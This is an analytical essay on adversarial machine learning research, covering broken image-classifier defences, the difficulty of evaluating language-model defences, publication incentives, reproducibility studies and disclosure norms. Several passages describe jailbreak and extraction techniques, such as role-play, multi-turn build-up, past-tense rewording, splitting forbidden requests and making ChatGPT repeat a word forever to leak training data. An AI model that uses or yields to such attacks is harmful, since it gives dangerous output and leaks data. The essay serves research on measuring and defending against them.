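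A more recent case is Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of an image and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. Diallo and Patras, who published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced its robust accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code.

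The line applied BPDA to the filter. BPDA helps when a step has no usable gradient, but Sabre's filter already had one, and the approximation replaced it with something worse. An attacker's tool had ended up protecting the defence. Diallo and Patras accepted the result and released new code, and Carlini broke that version and two more:

| Version | What went wrong with the gradient | Carlini's change | Result on CIFAR-10 |
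|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA replaced a good gradient with a poor one | Removed BPDA | 0% robust accuracy |
| 2 | A smoothed rounding step sloped the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Ignored the rounding while attacking | 0% |
| 4 | Attacks raised accuracy to 100%, for unknown reasons | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

For the second version, he had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself because Diallo and Patras had not supplied one. On handwritten digits, that version rounded every pixel to black or white, and his attack succeeded only 21% of the time. But Evans's group had reported in 2017 that attacks succeeded 13% of the time against the same rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to weaken the defence.

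The published paper contained warning signs. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was higher under attack (95.68%) than without one (83.57%). The paper also reported about 93% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to make any image plain grey. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 guidelines and a screenshot of the paper, and it identified both problems. He had told it which part to look at, which made its task easier than a reviewer's.

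Diallo and Patras replied that more noise triggers stronger filtering, so accuracy could well rise under attack. They accepted the argument about grey images in theory, but said that no attack was guaranteed to find them. That reply misses the point, because an attacker who knows the argument can submit a grey image without having to search for one.

Diallo and Patras also disagreed with Carlini about what "adaptive attack" meant. They had used the term to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image. They considered attacks designed against Sabre to be outside the paper's scope, and their threat model excluded attacks that don't use gradients. Carlini replied that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.

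He counted Sabre as the second defence with an obviously flawed evaluation at that conference in two years. Two papers are too few to compare the error rates of security and machine learning reviewers, but they do show that a security conference's approval does not guarantee a sound test, even five years after the guidelines.

### Language models

Adaptive evaluation works for image classifiers because the attacker's goal and limits are clear, gradients usually lead to strong attacks, and researchers can study a fixed copy of the model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue in *Position* (ICML 2026) that these conditions often fail for language models. They consider the new problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce little progress.

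Attacks on language models are hard to define, partly because there is no distance limit and partly because "harmful" has no exact meaning. If any prompt that produces harmful text counts as an attack, so does a request to repeat a harmful sentence, which reveals nothing new. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. This would be pointless for an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to be wrong, but someone who wants dangerous instructions from a language model does not care if its other abilities suffer.

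Attacks on language models are harder to compute because text comes in separate units. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but cannot change a word by a similarly small amount, so gradients are a much poorer guide. People still find better attacks than programs do, often by inventing a role for the model to play or by building up to a request over several messages. Defenders who cannot automate these attacks cannot easily train against them or include them in a test.

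Researchers usually test a defence by having a second language model judge whether each answer is harmful. Some judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss the harmful answers that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat the experiment.

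The difficulties of testing a defence vary by subject. With prompt injection, researchers can often check whether an attack succeeded, for instance whether the model sent an email it should not have. But the range of possible attacks is still unlimited, and a realistic test needs a working environment with tools for the model to use.

Rando and colleagues discuss four alternative views, one of which is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security. This may well be true, but it doesn't make the results any easier to measure. Another view is that jailbreaks are simpler to prevent than adversarial images. A classifier must label guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way, whereas a language model shouldn't explain how to build a bomb in any context. However, an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that look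 innocent.

Others think that filters and monitoring around the model can make attacks rare enough. The team accepts that such layers protect users, but objects that outsiders cannot properly test systems that are complicated and secret. Finally, some think that newer models are already harder to attack. The team replies that this may be true of typical attacks, but that most models still produce harmful answers under the best ones. Resistance to typical attacks matters a good deal to a company that wants to reduce everyday abuse, but it is less reassuring if a single successful attack could do serious harm.

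Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* and put more effort into remedies. They want some researchers to work on narrower tasks, such as getting a model to use a slur, because a program can recognise a slur more reliably than it can judge harm. They also favour using open models and shared leaderboards over attacking the latest commercial system.

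One interesting proposal is to test attacks on a model that keeps a secret key and reveals it only in response to a hidden phrase. The attacker has to make the model reveal the key. Researchers would know in advance that at least one successful input exists, so if an attack found none, the attack would be at fault. This would restore something like the test with unlimited changes, which exposes weak attacks on image classifiers. That test is of little use for ordinary language models because even unlimited attacks often fail without a lot of manual work.

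Schwinn and colleagues concede that simple tasks could draw attention away from real threats. For example, people discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. Automatic attacks had not revealed this, and a benchmark built around a hidden phrase probably would not have either. But the proposal is meant to complement research on real systems, and a better search algorithm would be useful for both.

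Outsiders had broken more than 50 defences from leading machine learning venues, but Schwinn's team predicted that something similar was unlikely to happen with language models, because the attacks take so much computation and labour. Later in 2025, researchers reported that many published defences for language models failed under adaptive attacks.

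## What each community publishes and rewards

One working attack is enough to break a defence, so we might expect more published attacks than defences. The balance also depends on what different conferences accept as a contribution and how they check it.

### What reviewers accept

In its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), the USENIX Security conference asks for a threat model in every paper on the security of machine learning. Authors must say who the attacker is, which parts of the system the attacker can target, and how general and practical the attack is. A paper on robustness must also involve someone who causes failures deliberately. For example, a machine learning conference could accept a paper on training an image classifier to cope better with fog if the method raised accuracy on a benchmark. USENIX Security would consider the same paper out of scope because no attacker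 causes the fog.

Machine learning conferences review papers more openly than security conferences do. ICLR publishes submissions and their reviews online, even for rejected papers, and NeurIPS publishes the reviews of papers it accepts. A reader who doubts a defence submitted to ICLR can check whether a reviewer had the same doubts. USENIX requires its committee to keep submissions confidential, and readers don't normally see the reviews.

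Security conferences have relied more on revision, as journals do. Their reviewers can ask for new experiments and judge the revised paper, whereas machine learning conferences usually decide after one round of discussion. This difference is shrinking. USENIX Security had revisions in 2025 but dropped major ones for 2026. Its reviewers now accept a paper, reject it, or accept it on condition that the authors make small changes within two weeks. But NDSS still offered major and minor revisions for its 2026 meeting, according to secartifacts' *Call for Artifacts*, and SaTML, the joint conference, has kept major revisions.

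### Counting attacks and defences

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University tried to measure the balance between attack and defence research. He classified the works cited by 16 systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers, nearly all from security conferences. He counted a paper as an attack if its main contribution was to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness, and as a defence if it mainly prevented, detected or limited such attacks, or proved that they would fail. He excluded surveys, datasets and papers with no clear leaning. After removing duplicates, he had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

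The ratio varied widely with where the cited papers had appeared:

| Venue of the cited papers | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 (189 to 90) |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| All artificial intelligence venues | 1.12 (332 to 297) |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
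| AAAI (general artificial intelligence) | 0.71 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 10.00 |
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |

Zhang inferred that security research has a general publishing norm that favours attacks and that the main machine learning conferences are more open to defences. He attributed the high ratios in computer vision to the long influence of adversarial examples there.

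The inference is weaker than the table suggests, because Zhang counted what survey authors chose to cite. A survey of one kind of attack will naturally cite attack papers, and two surveys have a large effect on the overall ratio of attack to defence papers. Suya and colleagues' SoK on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another SoK, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting duplicates, the 16 surveys cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. Excluding the survey of black-box attacks would lower the ratio to 1.10, and excluding only the one on certified robustness would raise it to 1.92.

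These two surveys may also explain part of the difference between venues. Many black-box attacks target image classifiers, so papers on them often appear at vision conferences, while much of the work on certified robustness appears at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Some of the ratios probably come from very few papers, and ECCV's ratio of exactly 17 could mean 17 attacks and one defence.

The labels also involve judgement. Zhang classified tools against facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but people can use them to protect their privacy. Swapping the two labels for that survey alone would lower the overall ratio from 1.40 to 1.26. He worked mainly from the papers' titles and the surveys' descriptions of them, and he does not report how often two people would agree on a label.

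The trend is also uncertain. Attacks pulled ahead in about 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. The gap then narrowed, but Zhang warned against reading this as a change in research, because surveys take years to write and cite few recent papers.

Zhang also counted the citations in 21 other surveys. He could calculate a ratio of attack papers to defence papers for only 15 of them. The ratios ranged from 0.31 to 5.13, and he reported an average of 2.15. Averaging ratios, however, gives the most lopsided surveys a lot of influence. The surveys cited an average of about 42 attack papers and 29 defence papers, or about 1.4 attacks per defence.

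Surveys of the field therefore seem to cite more attacks than defences, though not by a large margin. The contrast between security and machine learning conferences is plausible, but testing it would require a random sample of papers from each. Zhang himself recommends a larger count that doesn't depend on surveys.

### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Zhang's first explanation is that attackers can find something new to publish more easily, because they can apply a known technique to a new target, and every new language model is a new target. An attack paper also needs less evidence. It only has to show one model failing under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and datasets, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much slower or less accurate. A defence paper loses most of its value if someone later breaks the defence,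 but an attack paper can still offer a useful insight after the model's developer has fixed the flaw.

Attacks can also cost less to study than defences. Researchers have extracted neural networks with fairly accessible laboratory equipment by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. Preventing this may require new hardware, which a university group can rarely build and deploy. Companies can deploy defences but have little reason to publish them. This suggests that the literature makes the imbalance between attacks and defences look larger than it is in practice.

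Most of these explanations apply to both communities, so they don't explain why the ratios differ. Benchmarks may partly explain the difference. A defence that raises robust accuracy from 50% to 55% counts as progress in a field that rewards higher scores, while a security reviewer may see little value in a system that still fails 45% of the time. Machine learning conferences may also have accepted more defences because few of their reviewers knew how to break them, a shortage Carlini had complained about.

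Zhang considered the objection that an immature field needs attacks most, since nobody can defend a system before learning how it fails. On this view, calling for more defences would produce premature ones that give false confidence. He replied that researchers have been studying some threats for years, including adversarial examples and the theft of models through queries, and that the gap grew as the field matured. His reply is more convincing for image classifiers than for language models, which keep acquiring abilities, such as using tools, that make new kinds of attack possible.

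A second objection is that there are already enough defence papers, but not enough people to turn them into working protection. Zhang partly agreed, and widened his proposal to include deployment, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they have learned. He didn't say which incentives would achieve this. The Internet Defense Prize, which Meta funds and USENIX has helped to award since 2014, is one existing incentive. Winners must provide a working prototype, and the prize particularly favours prevention and defence.

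Broken defences are another reason to be cautious about Zhang's ratio. Carlini and his colleagues broke the defences in thirteen papers, and more papers like those would improve the ratio without making anyone safer.

### Whether the results can be repeated

Machine learning results depend on details that a paper may leave out, such as how long a model trained or which examples went into the test set. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined how well security researchers report such details. They searched the four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022 for every paper whose system used machine learning, and found 744. These include papers on detecting malware and guessing passwords as well as attacks on models, so the study covers much more than adversarial robustness.

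| Year | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 28 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 39 | 85 | 80 | 93 | 174 | 151 |

(The yearly figures in the team's chart add up to 745, one more than the stated total.) The yearly number more than doubled in 2018 and almost doubled again in 2021, so security reviewers had to judge far more machine learning research than before.

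The team found code for 298 of the 744 papers, or 40%. They followed the instructions, spent up to an hour fixing problems, and allowed up to ten hours for training a model. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. Only 44% of the programs ran, and 59 gave the published results, which is 20% of the papers with code and 8% of all the papers. One program was supposed to demonstrate a gain in performance but printed only "DONE!". Another came without its data, and collecting new data required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

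A paper can fail this test and still be correct. Software that worked in 2016 may no longer run because the libraries it needs have changed, and a specialist with a week would have fixed some of the programs that the team could not get running in an hour. But the age of the software does not explain why many papers also left out details. Of the 744 papers, 267 did not describe their models' settings at all, and 168 did not describe the training.

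Olszewski and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to reimplement 255 machine learning papers from their descriptions, without the original code. It succeeded 62% of the time, but the methods were too different for a fair comparison with the 20% success rate in Olszewski's study. We therefore cannot tell whether security papers are less reproducible than machine learning papers.

### Checking the code

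Several security conferences now have artefact evaluation committees, which examine the code and data behind accepted papers and award badges. USENIX Security introduced one in 2020. In 2022, authors submitted artefacts for 114 papers, and the committee certified that 98 worked and 65 reproduced their papers' results. Olszewski and colleagues rechecked 19 of the artefacts and agreed with the committee on 15.

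They found no statistically significant rise in the share of papers with code after 2020 ($p=0.068$). This result is weak evidence about the committee's effect, because the test covered all four conferences and only USENIX had a committee during the period. At USENIX, code that authors had submitted to the committee seemed to work more often, but there were too few cases for a test.

A follow-up study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), examined 2,009 papers on all kinds of security from four smaller conferences. Two of these, ACSAC and WiSec, had run artefact committees since 2017 and the other two had none, which allowed better comparisons than in the earlier study. Just 3.9% of the papers had artefacts that reproduced their results. At ACSAC, over 90% of artefacts went through the committee, and those that did were more likely to run.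 WiSec's artefacts were about as good as those at the conferences without committees. A committee therefore seems to help only if most authors take part, although authors with working code may also be more willing to submit it.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the usual badges for working code show that the code can produce results, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper. An author could submit working code and still report figures from a more favourable run.

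USENIX tightened its sharing rules for the 2026 conference, requiring authors to provide their artefacts with the submission, so that reviewers could use them, or explain why they couldn't. It also warned that it would reject accepted papers whose authors withheld artefacts without a satisfactory reason. Checks on whether the code works remain optional. Sharing is already common at the leading conferences, where *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) collected source code for 1,388 papers from 2023 to 2025.

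Replicating other people's work earns less encouragement. USENIX invited replication papers for 2026, but its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the following year rules them out. In machine learning, NeurIPS has instead invited the public to check its papers through a reproducibility challenge.

### Machine learning mistakes in security papers

Code that runs correctly can still implement a flawed experiment. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) described ten common mistakes in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2022. They looked for these mistakes in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. The team included Rieck, Cavallaro and Pierazzi, who later had roles at SaTML.

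| Mistake | What goes wrong | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 90% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 73% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The paper ignores attacks on the learning system itself | Over 50% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits | Over 50% |
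| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen score hides failures that matter in use | Over 50% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut that has nothing to do with security | 20% |
| Base rate fallacy | The paper ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

The last two figures count only papers in which the mistake was fully present, while the others include partial cases. The remaining three mistakes were inaccurate labels, tuning a model on the test data, and comparing it with too few alternatives. Every paper had at least three of the ten mistakes, and the papers' text discussed only 22% of the instances.

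To illustrate the base rate fallacy, suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious files and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Given 10,000 harmless files and 100 malicious ones, it will raise 100 false alarms and 99 correct ones. About half of the alarms are false, even though both error rates are only 1%.

Arp and colleagues also measured the effect of such mistakes. Researchers often collect harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. A detector can then do well by learning which store an app came from. The team trained DREBIN, the malware detector that Pierazzi's group had attacked, on such a mixture, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem. In one of the experiments,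 an address belonging to Google's store was one of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless.

The team chose the 30 papers as examples to cover many topics, so the percentages may not hold for security research in general. Of the 135 original authors the team contacted, 49 replied, and they mostly accepted the criticism. All of them agreed that their paper might have at least one of the mistakes, and they admitted to 2.77 on average.

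Machine learning courses warn against data snooping and tuning on the test set, and here security researchers were applying those standards to their own field. The threat model, however, is security's own standard. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that 60% of papers had an inappropriate threat model. These researchers were building detectors for malware and network attacks, yet many failed to consider that an attacker might target the detector.

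Language models have brought new versions of the same problems. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), including Arp, checked 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine kinds of mistake and found at least one in every paper. Authors had discussed only 15.7% of the mistakes found in their papers. One mistake is writing "ChatGPT" without giving the exact version, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat. Another is testing a model on examples that may have been in its training data. When the team added 20% of the test data to a model's training data, its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

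### Telling the vendor first

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product customarily tell its maker before the public, so that it can be fixed before criminals learn of it. For 2026, USENIX expected researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it, and warned that it might reject a paper if they had not done so before submission and had no convincing ethical reason to wait. Authors also had to say whom they had told and what had happened. ACM CCS adopted the same ethics policy for 2026. For 2027, USENIX no longer requires a written discussion of ethics, but reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

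Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint as soon as a paper is ready. This did little harm when the paper described adversarial examples for a classifier trained on a public photo dataset, because nobody depended on that classifier. There was often no one to warn, either. If nearly every neural network has the same weakness, no single company is responsible for it, and researchers could wait years for a fix. USENIX also allows authors to post preprints during review, so this practice conflicts with the security custom of warning the vendor first only when a preprint would reveal a flaw in a working product.

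Commercial language models have made this conflict common, because an attack can be both a finding about neural networks and a flaw in a product with millions of users. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce text from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited the 90 days customary in security, and posted a preprint on 28 November, as is customary in machine learning.

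Ninety days may be enough to block a particular prompt, but removing the underlying weakness can require training a new model, and other companies' models may have the same weakness. Publishing the code makes an attack even easier to repeat, so USENIX makes an exception to its sharing rules and lets authors withhold artefacts that people could misuse before defences are in place.

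## Is the work about security or about how models learn?

Most papers on adversarial images attack a classifier that nobody uses, so there is no vendor to warn, yet many describe the images as a security threat. If the purpose is security, we should judge a paper by whether it makes attacks harder for someone with a reason to attempt them. If the purpose is to learn how neural networks work, the attacker's motives don't matter, because the attack is only a way to find informative mistakes. Researchers argued about this openly in 2018 and 2019, and their positions didn't simply depend on their field. The best-known demand that papers study realistic threats came from a team mostly at Google Brain, a machine learning laboratory.

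### A threat without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues looked at defence papers that claimed a security purpose. Well over fifty used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by up to epsilon. The team compared these rules with what attackers might want to do in practice, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker may submit:

| Constraint on the attacker | What she may submit | Example |
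|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face recognition camera and a guard |
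| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A paper that claims to improve security should defend against something a real attacker would do.
2. The usual rules come closest to requiring undetectable changes, and no real attacker seems to need those.
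3. Even if one did, a norm is a poor measure of what people notice.
4. Defences designed for the usual rules do little against attackers who ignore them, and often make the model worse on ordinary inputs.
5. Researchers should therefore adopt realistic rules or give another reason for the work, probably that it improves machine learning.

The claim that nobody needs undetectable changes rests on a search by five people, who described their examples as sketches, so someone could still find a counterexample. People who alter their photographs to escape facial recognition are close to being one. They would like the pictures to look the same, but most would presumably accept a visible change if an invisible one failed. Stealth may help an attacker avoid blame or continue for longer, but she can usually proceed without it.

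Defence papers often used the example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a person who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A fallen sign defeats the detector in any light and from any angle, and the vandal needs no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over. This reply leaves out one advantage of a subtler attack. People report a fallen sign and may not report one with a few stickers on it. But the stickers in the best-known experiment were easy to see, so an attacker doesn't need invisible changes to get this advantage.

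The point about norms is sound. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel or rotating it slightly is a large change under any of the usual norms, but hardly anyone will notice it. Two altered pictures can also be equally far from the original in the $L_2$ norm yet look completely different from each other.

To find out whether a good defence would also work against other attacks, the team tested Madry's adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken it under the limit it was trained for, a change of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team changed only the background, by as much as they liked, the network got every image wrong, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a random line across the image required no knowledge of the network and caused an error after a median of six attempts. Madry's team had never claimed robustness to such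 changes, so the experiment counts against the security argument more than against the network.

An attacker can also submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences make it easier because they increase the model's errors on unmodified images, and the researchers conclude that we should assume such a defence reduces security.

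The paper records the disagreement of Goodfellow, one of its five authors. He thought that the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and reuse one. The fast gradient sign method produces only one altered image from each original, a tiny share of the images within the limit, but that image will fool most undefended networks. He also thought that basic research on small changes might help security later, which made it a third option besides realistic rules and a purely machine learning motive.

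### Errors that are worth more to an attacker

Goodfellow developed the first of these points in his 2018 lecture. He argued that security now needed some goals of its own, whereas researchers had assumed that a better model would also be more secure. Between two models that make equally many errors, he would prefer the one that is less confident when it is wrong, and whose errors are harder to find, less likely to recur on the same input and less valuable to the attacker. It should also be harder to copy by querying it, and less likely to fail on adversarial examples made for a similar model.

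Accuracy doesn't measure whether an attacker can profit from a model's mistakes. Two programs that read the amounts on cheques might each make one mistake in a thousand. If the first sometimes reads $900 as $100 and the second sometimes reads $100 as $900, a fraudster who deposits cheques can profit only from the second.

Some of these goals are hard to test. Masking a model's gradients or randomizing its answers also makes errors harder to find or repeat, but only until somebody designs an adaptive attack.

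Goodfellow also proposed a way to decide how much ordinary accuracy a defence is worth. Let $A_0$ and $R_0$ be the accuracy of an undefended model on clean and attacked inputs, and let $A_1$ and $R_1$ be the same figures for a defended one. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when the share of attacked inputs is

$$p=\frac{A_0-A_1}{(A_0-A_1)+(R_1-R_0)}.$$

For one defence on ImageNet, he put this share at about 7.1%. A company that expected a smaller share of attacks would do better with the undefended model. He warned that a stronger attack would lower the robust accuracies and change the answer. He also warned that a weaker model might attract more attacks, while the calculation assumes that both models face the same share.

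### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers who study how models learn instead ask why small changes to an input can fool a model at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar, Madry and colleagues at MIT proposed that these changes exploit real patterns in the data.

They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

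$$\mathbb E[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Suppose a faint texture has an average value of 0.5 on cats ($y=+1$) and $-0.5$ on dogs ($y=-1$). Its average agreement with the label is $\rho=0.5$, so it is useful. If an attacker can shift it by 0.8 without visibly changing the picture, that agreement falls to $0.5-0.8=-0.3$, and on average the texture points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

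To test whether such features exist in real photographs, they built a training set that looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the small photographs with ten labels.
2. Choose a new label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always turns one label into another, such as "dog" into "cat".
3. Change the image slightly, so that the network assigns it the new label.
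4. Store the altered image with the new label. To a person, it is a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
5. Train a second network from scratch on these images, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary reduced ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
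| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for the fixed rule is more striking than it looks. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time, but a network that had learned only what people can see would do worse. It would have seen thousands of dogs labeled "cat", so it would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The second network must therefore have learned something from the small changes that also holds for unaltered photographs of cats.

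Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the first network had been using genuine but fragile patterns, which the attack then altered. This would also explain why the same altered image often fools several networks. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar patterns, so changing one of those patterns affects them all. In a test with five network designs, the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned best from the relabelled images.

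The team also tested the opposite case by constructing images that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had some robustness, although its training had included no attacks. The training data must therefore be part of why networks are vulnerable.

### Objections and a reply

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with the team's replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced the exchange.

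Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He looked for changes that would fool one network $f$ while ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, kept giving the correct label $y$. If $t$ is the wrong label he wanted, the attack minimises

$$\text{loss}_f(x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\text{loss}_{f_i}(x,y).$$

At a limit of 8/255, this attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. A network trained on the ordinary adversarial examples got 23.7% of normal test images right, while one trained on his examples got 2.5%. The second network had learned to give every animal the wrong name, as a person would have if taught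 from the same images.

He also built a problem with no fragile patterns to find. Each image is entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a network until it had memorised 99.9% of 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip almost every answer. The weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, and stopping the training early prevented it.

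In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the small changes contain faint traces of patterns that people can see. He trained a linear classifier using only features he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-label version of CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so visible patterns explain part of that result. (He compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%.) With the fixed rule, the classifier did worse than guessing, at 6.81%, so the fixed-rule experiment is better evidence for invisible patterns.

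Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered photographs with only wrong labels, and it still did well on normal test images. He considered the relabelling experiment a special case of learning from another model's mistakes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the comparison and thought it supported their view. If a mediocre model labels a horse on grass as a frog, the wrong label still carries the information that frogs often appear on green backgrounds, which a second model can learn only because it is true of real frogs.

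Engstrom and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They claimed only that some do, so correcting a network's other flaws would not be enough to make it robust. This claim is narrower than the original paper's title suggests, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict it.

They also argued that networks trained with the fixed rule follow the invisible patterns more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary attacks support this only in part. With an $L_2$ limit, the new network matched the true labels 33.2% of the time and the shifted labels, which follow the visible content, 27.3% of the time. With an $L_\infty$ limit, it matched the true labels 23.7% of the time and the shifted labels 40.4% of the time. So which patterns a network follows more seems to depend on how the attacker made the changes.

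### Errors under random noise

Nic Ford, Gilmer and others argued in 2019 that adversarial examples are what we should expect from any model that makes mistakes under random noise. A linear classifier shows why. Suppose that an image is at a distance $d$ from the boundary, and that we add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, so the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is

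$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. An error rate of 1% means that $d\approx2.33\sigma$. But the noise as a whole has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt n$ for $n$ pixel values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, which gives $388\sigma$. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

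Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million would move the boundary only to $4.75\sigma$, roughly twice as far. A model can therefore become 10,000 times more reliable under noise and still be easy to attack. Neural networks have curved boundaries, but a theorem about Gaussian noise implies that, at the same error rate, typical noisy copies are no further from an error than they would be with a flat boundary. Gilmer and colleagues described an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million random test inputs.

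This account is compatible with the one from MIT. The arithmetic explains why an error is so close, and the relabelling experiment suggests what the attacker changes to reach it. Networks can use detail that people miss. They can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet with photographs filtered until only the finest detail remains, which look plain grey to a person.

Even if errors under noise and attack are related, training against one doesn't always help with the other. Adversarial training has lowered accuracy on images with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed in their replies that norm-bounded changes are a very small part of what models should withstand.

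### Separating the two kinds of error

More recent work has tried to measure how many adversarial examples rely on useful patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10. They got 62.0% accuracy with random labels, which is close to the original result, and 33.4% with a fixed rule, which is ten points below the original but still far above guessing.

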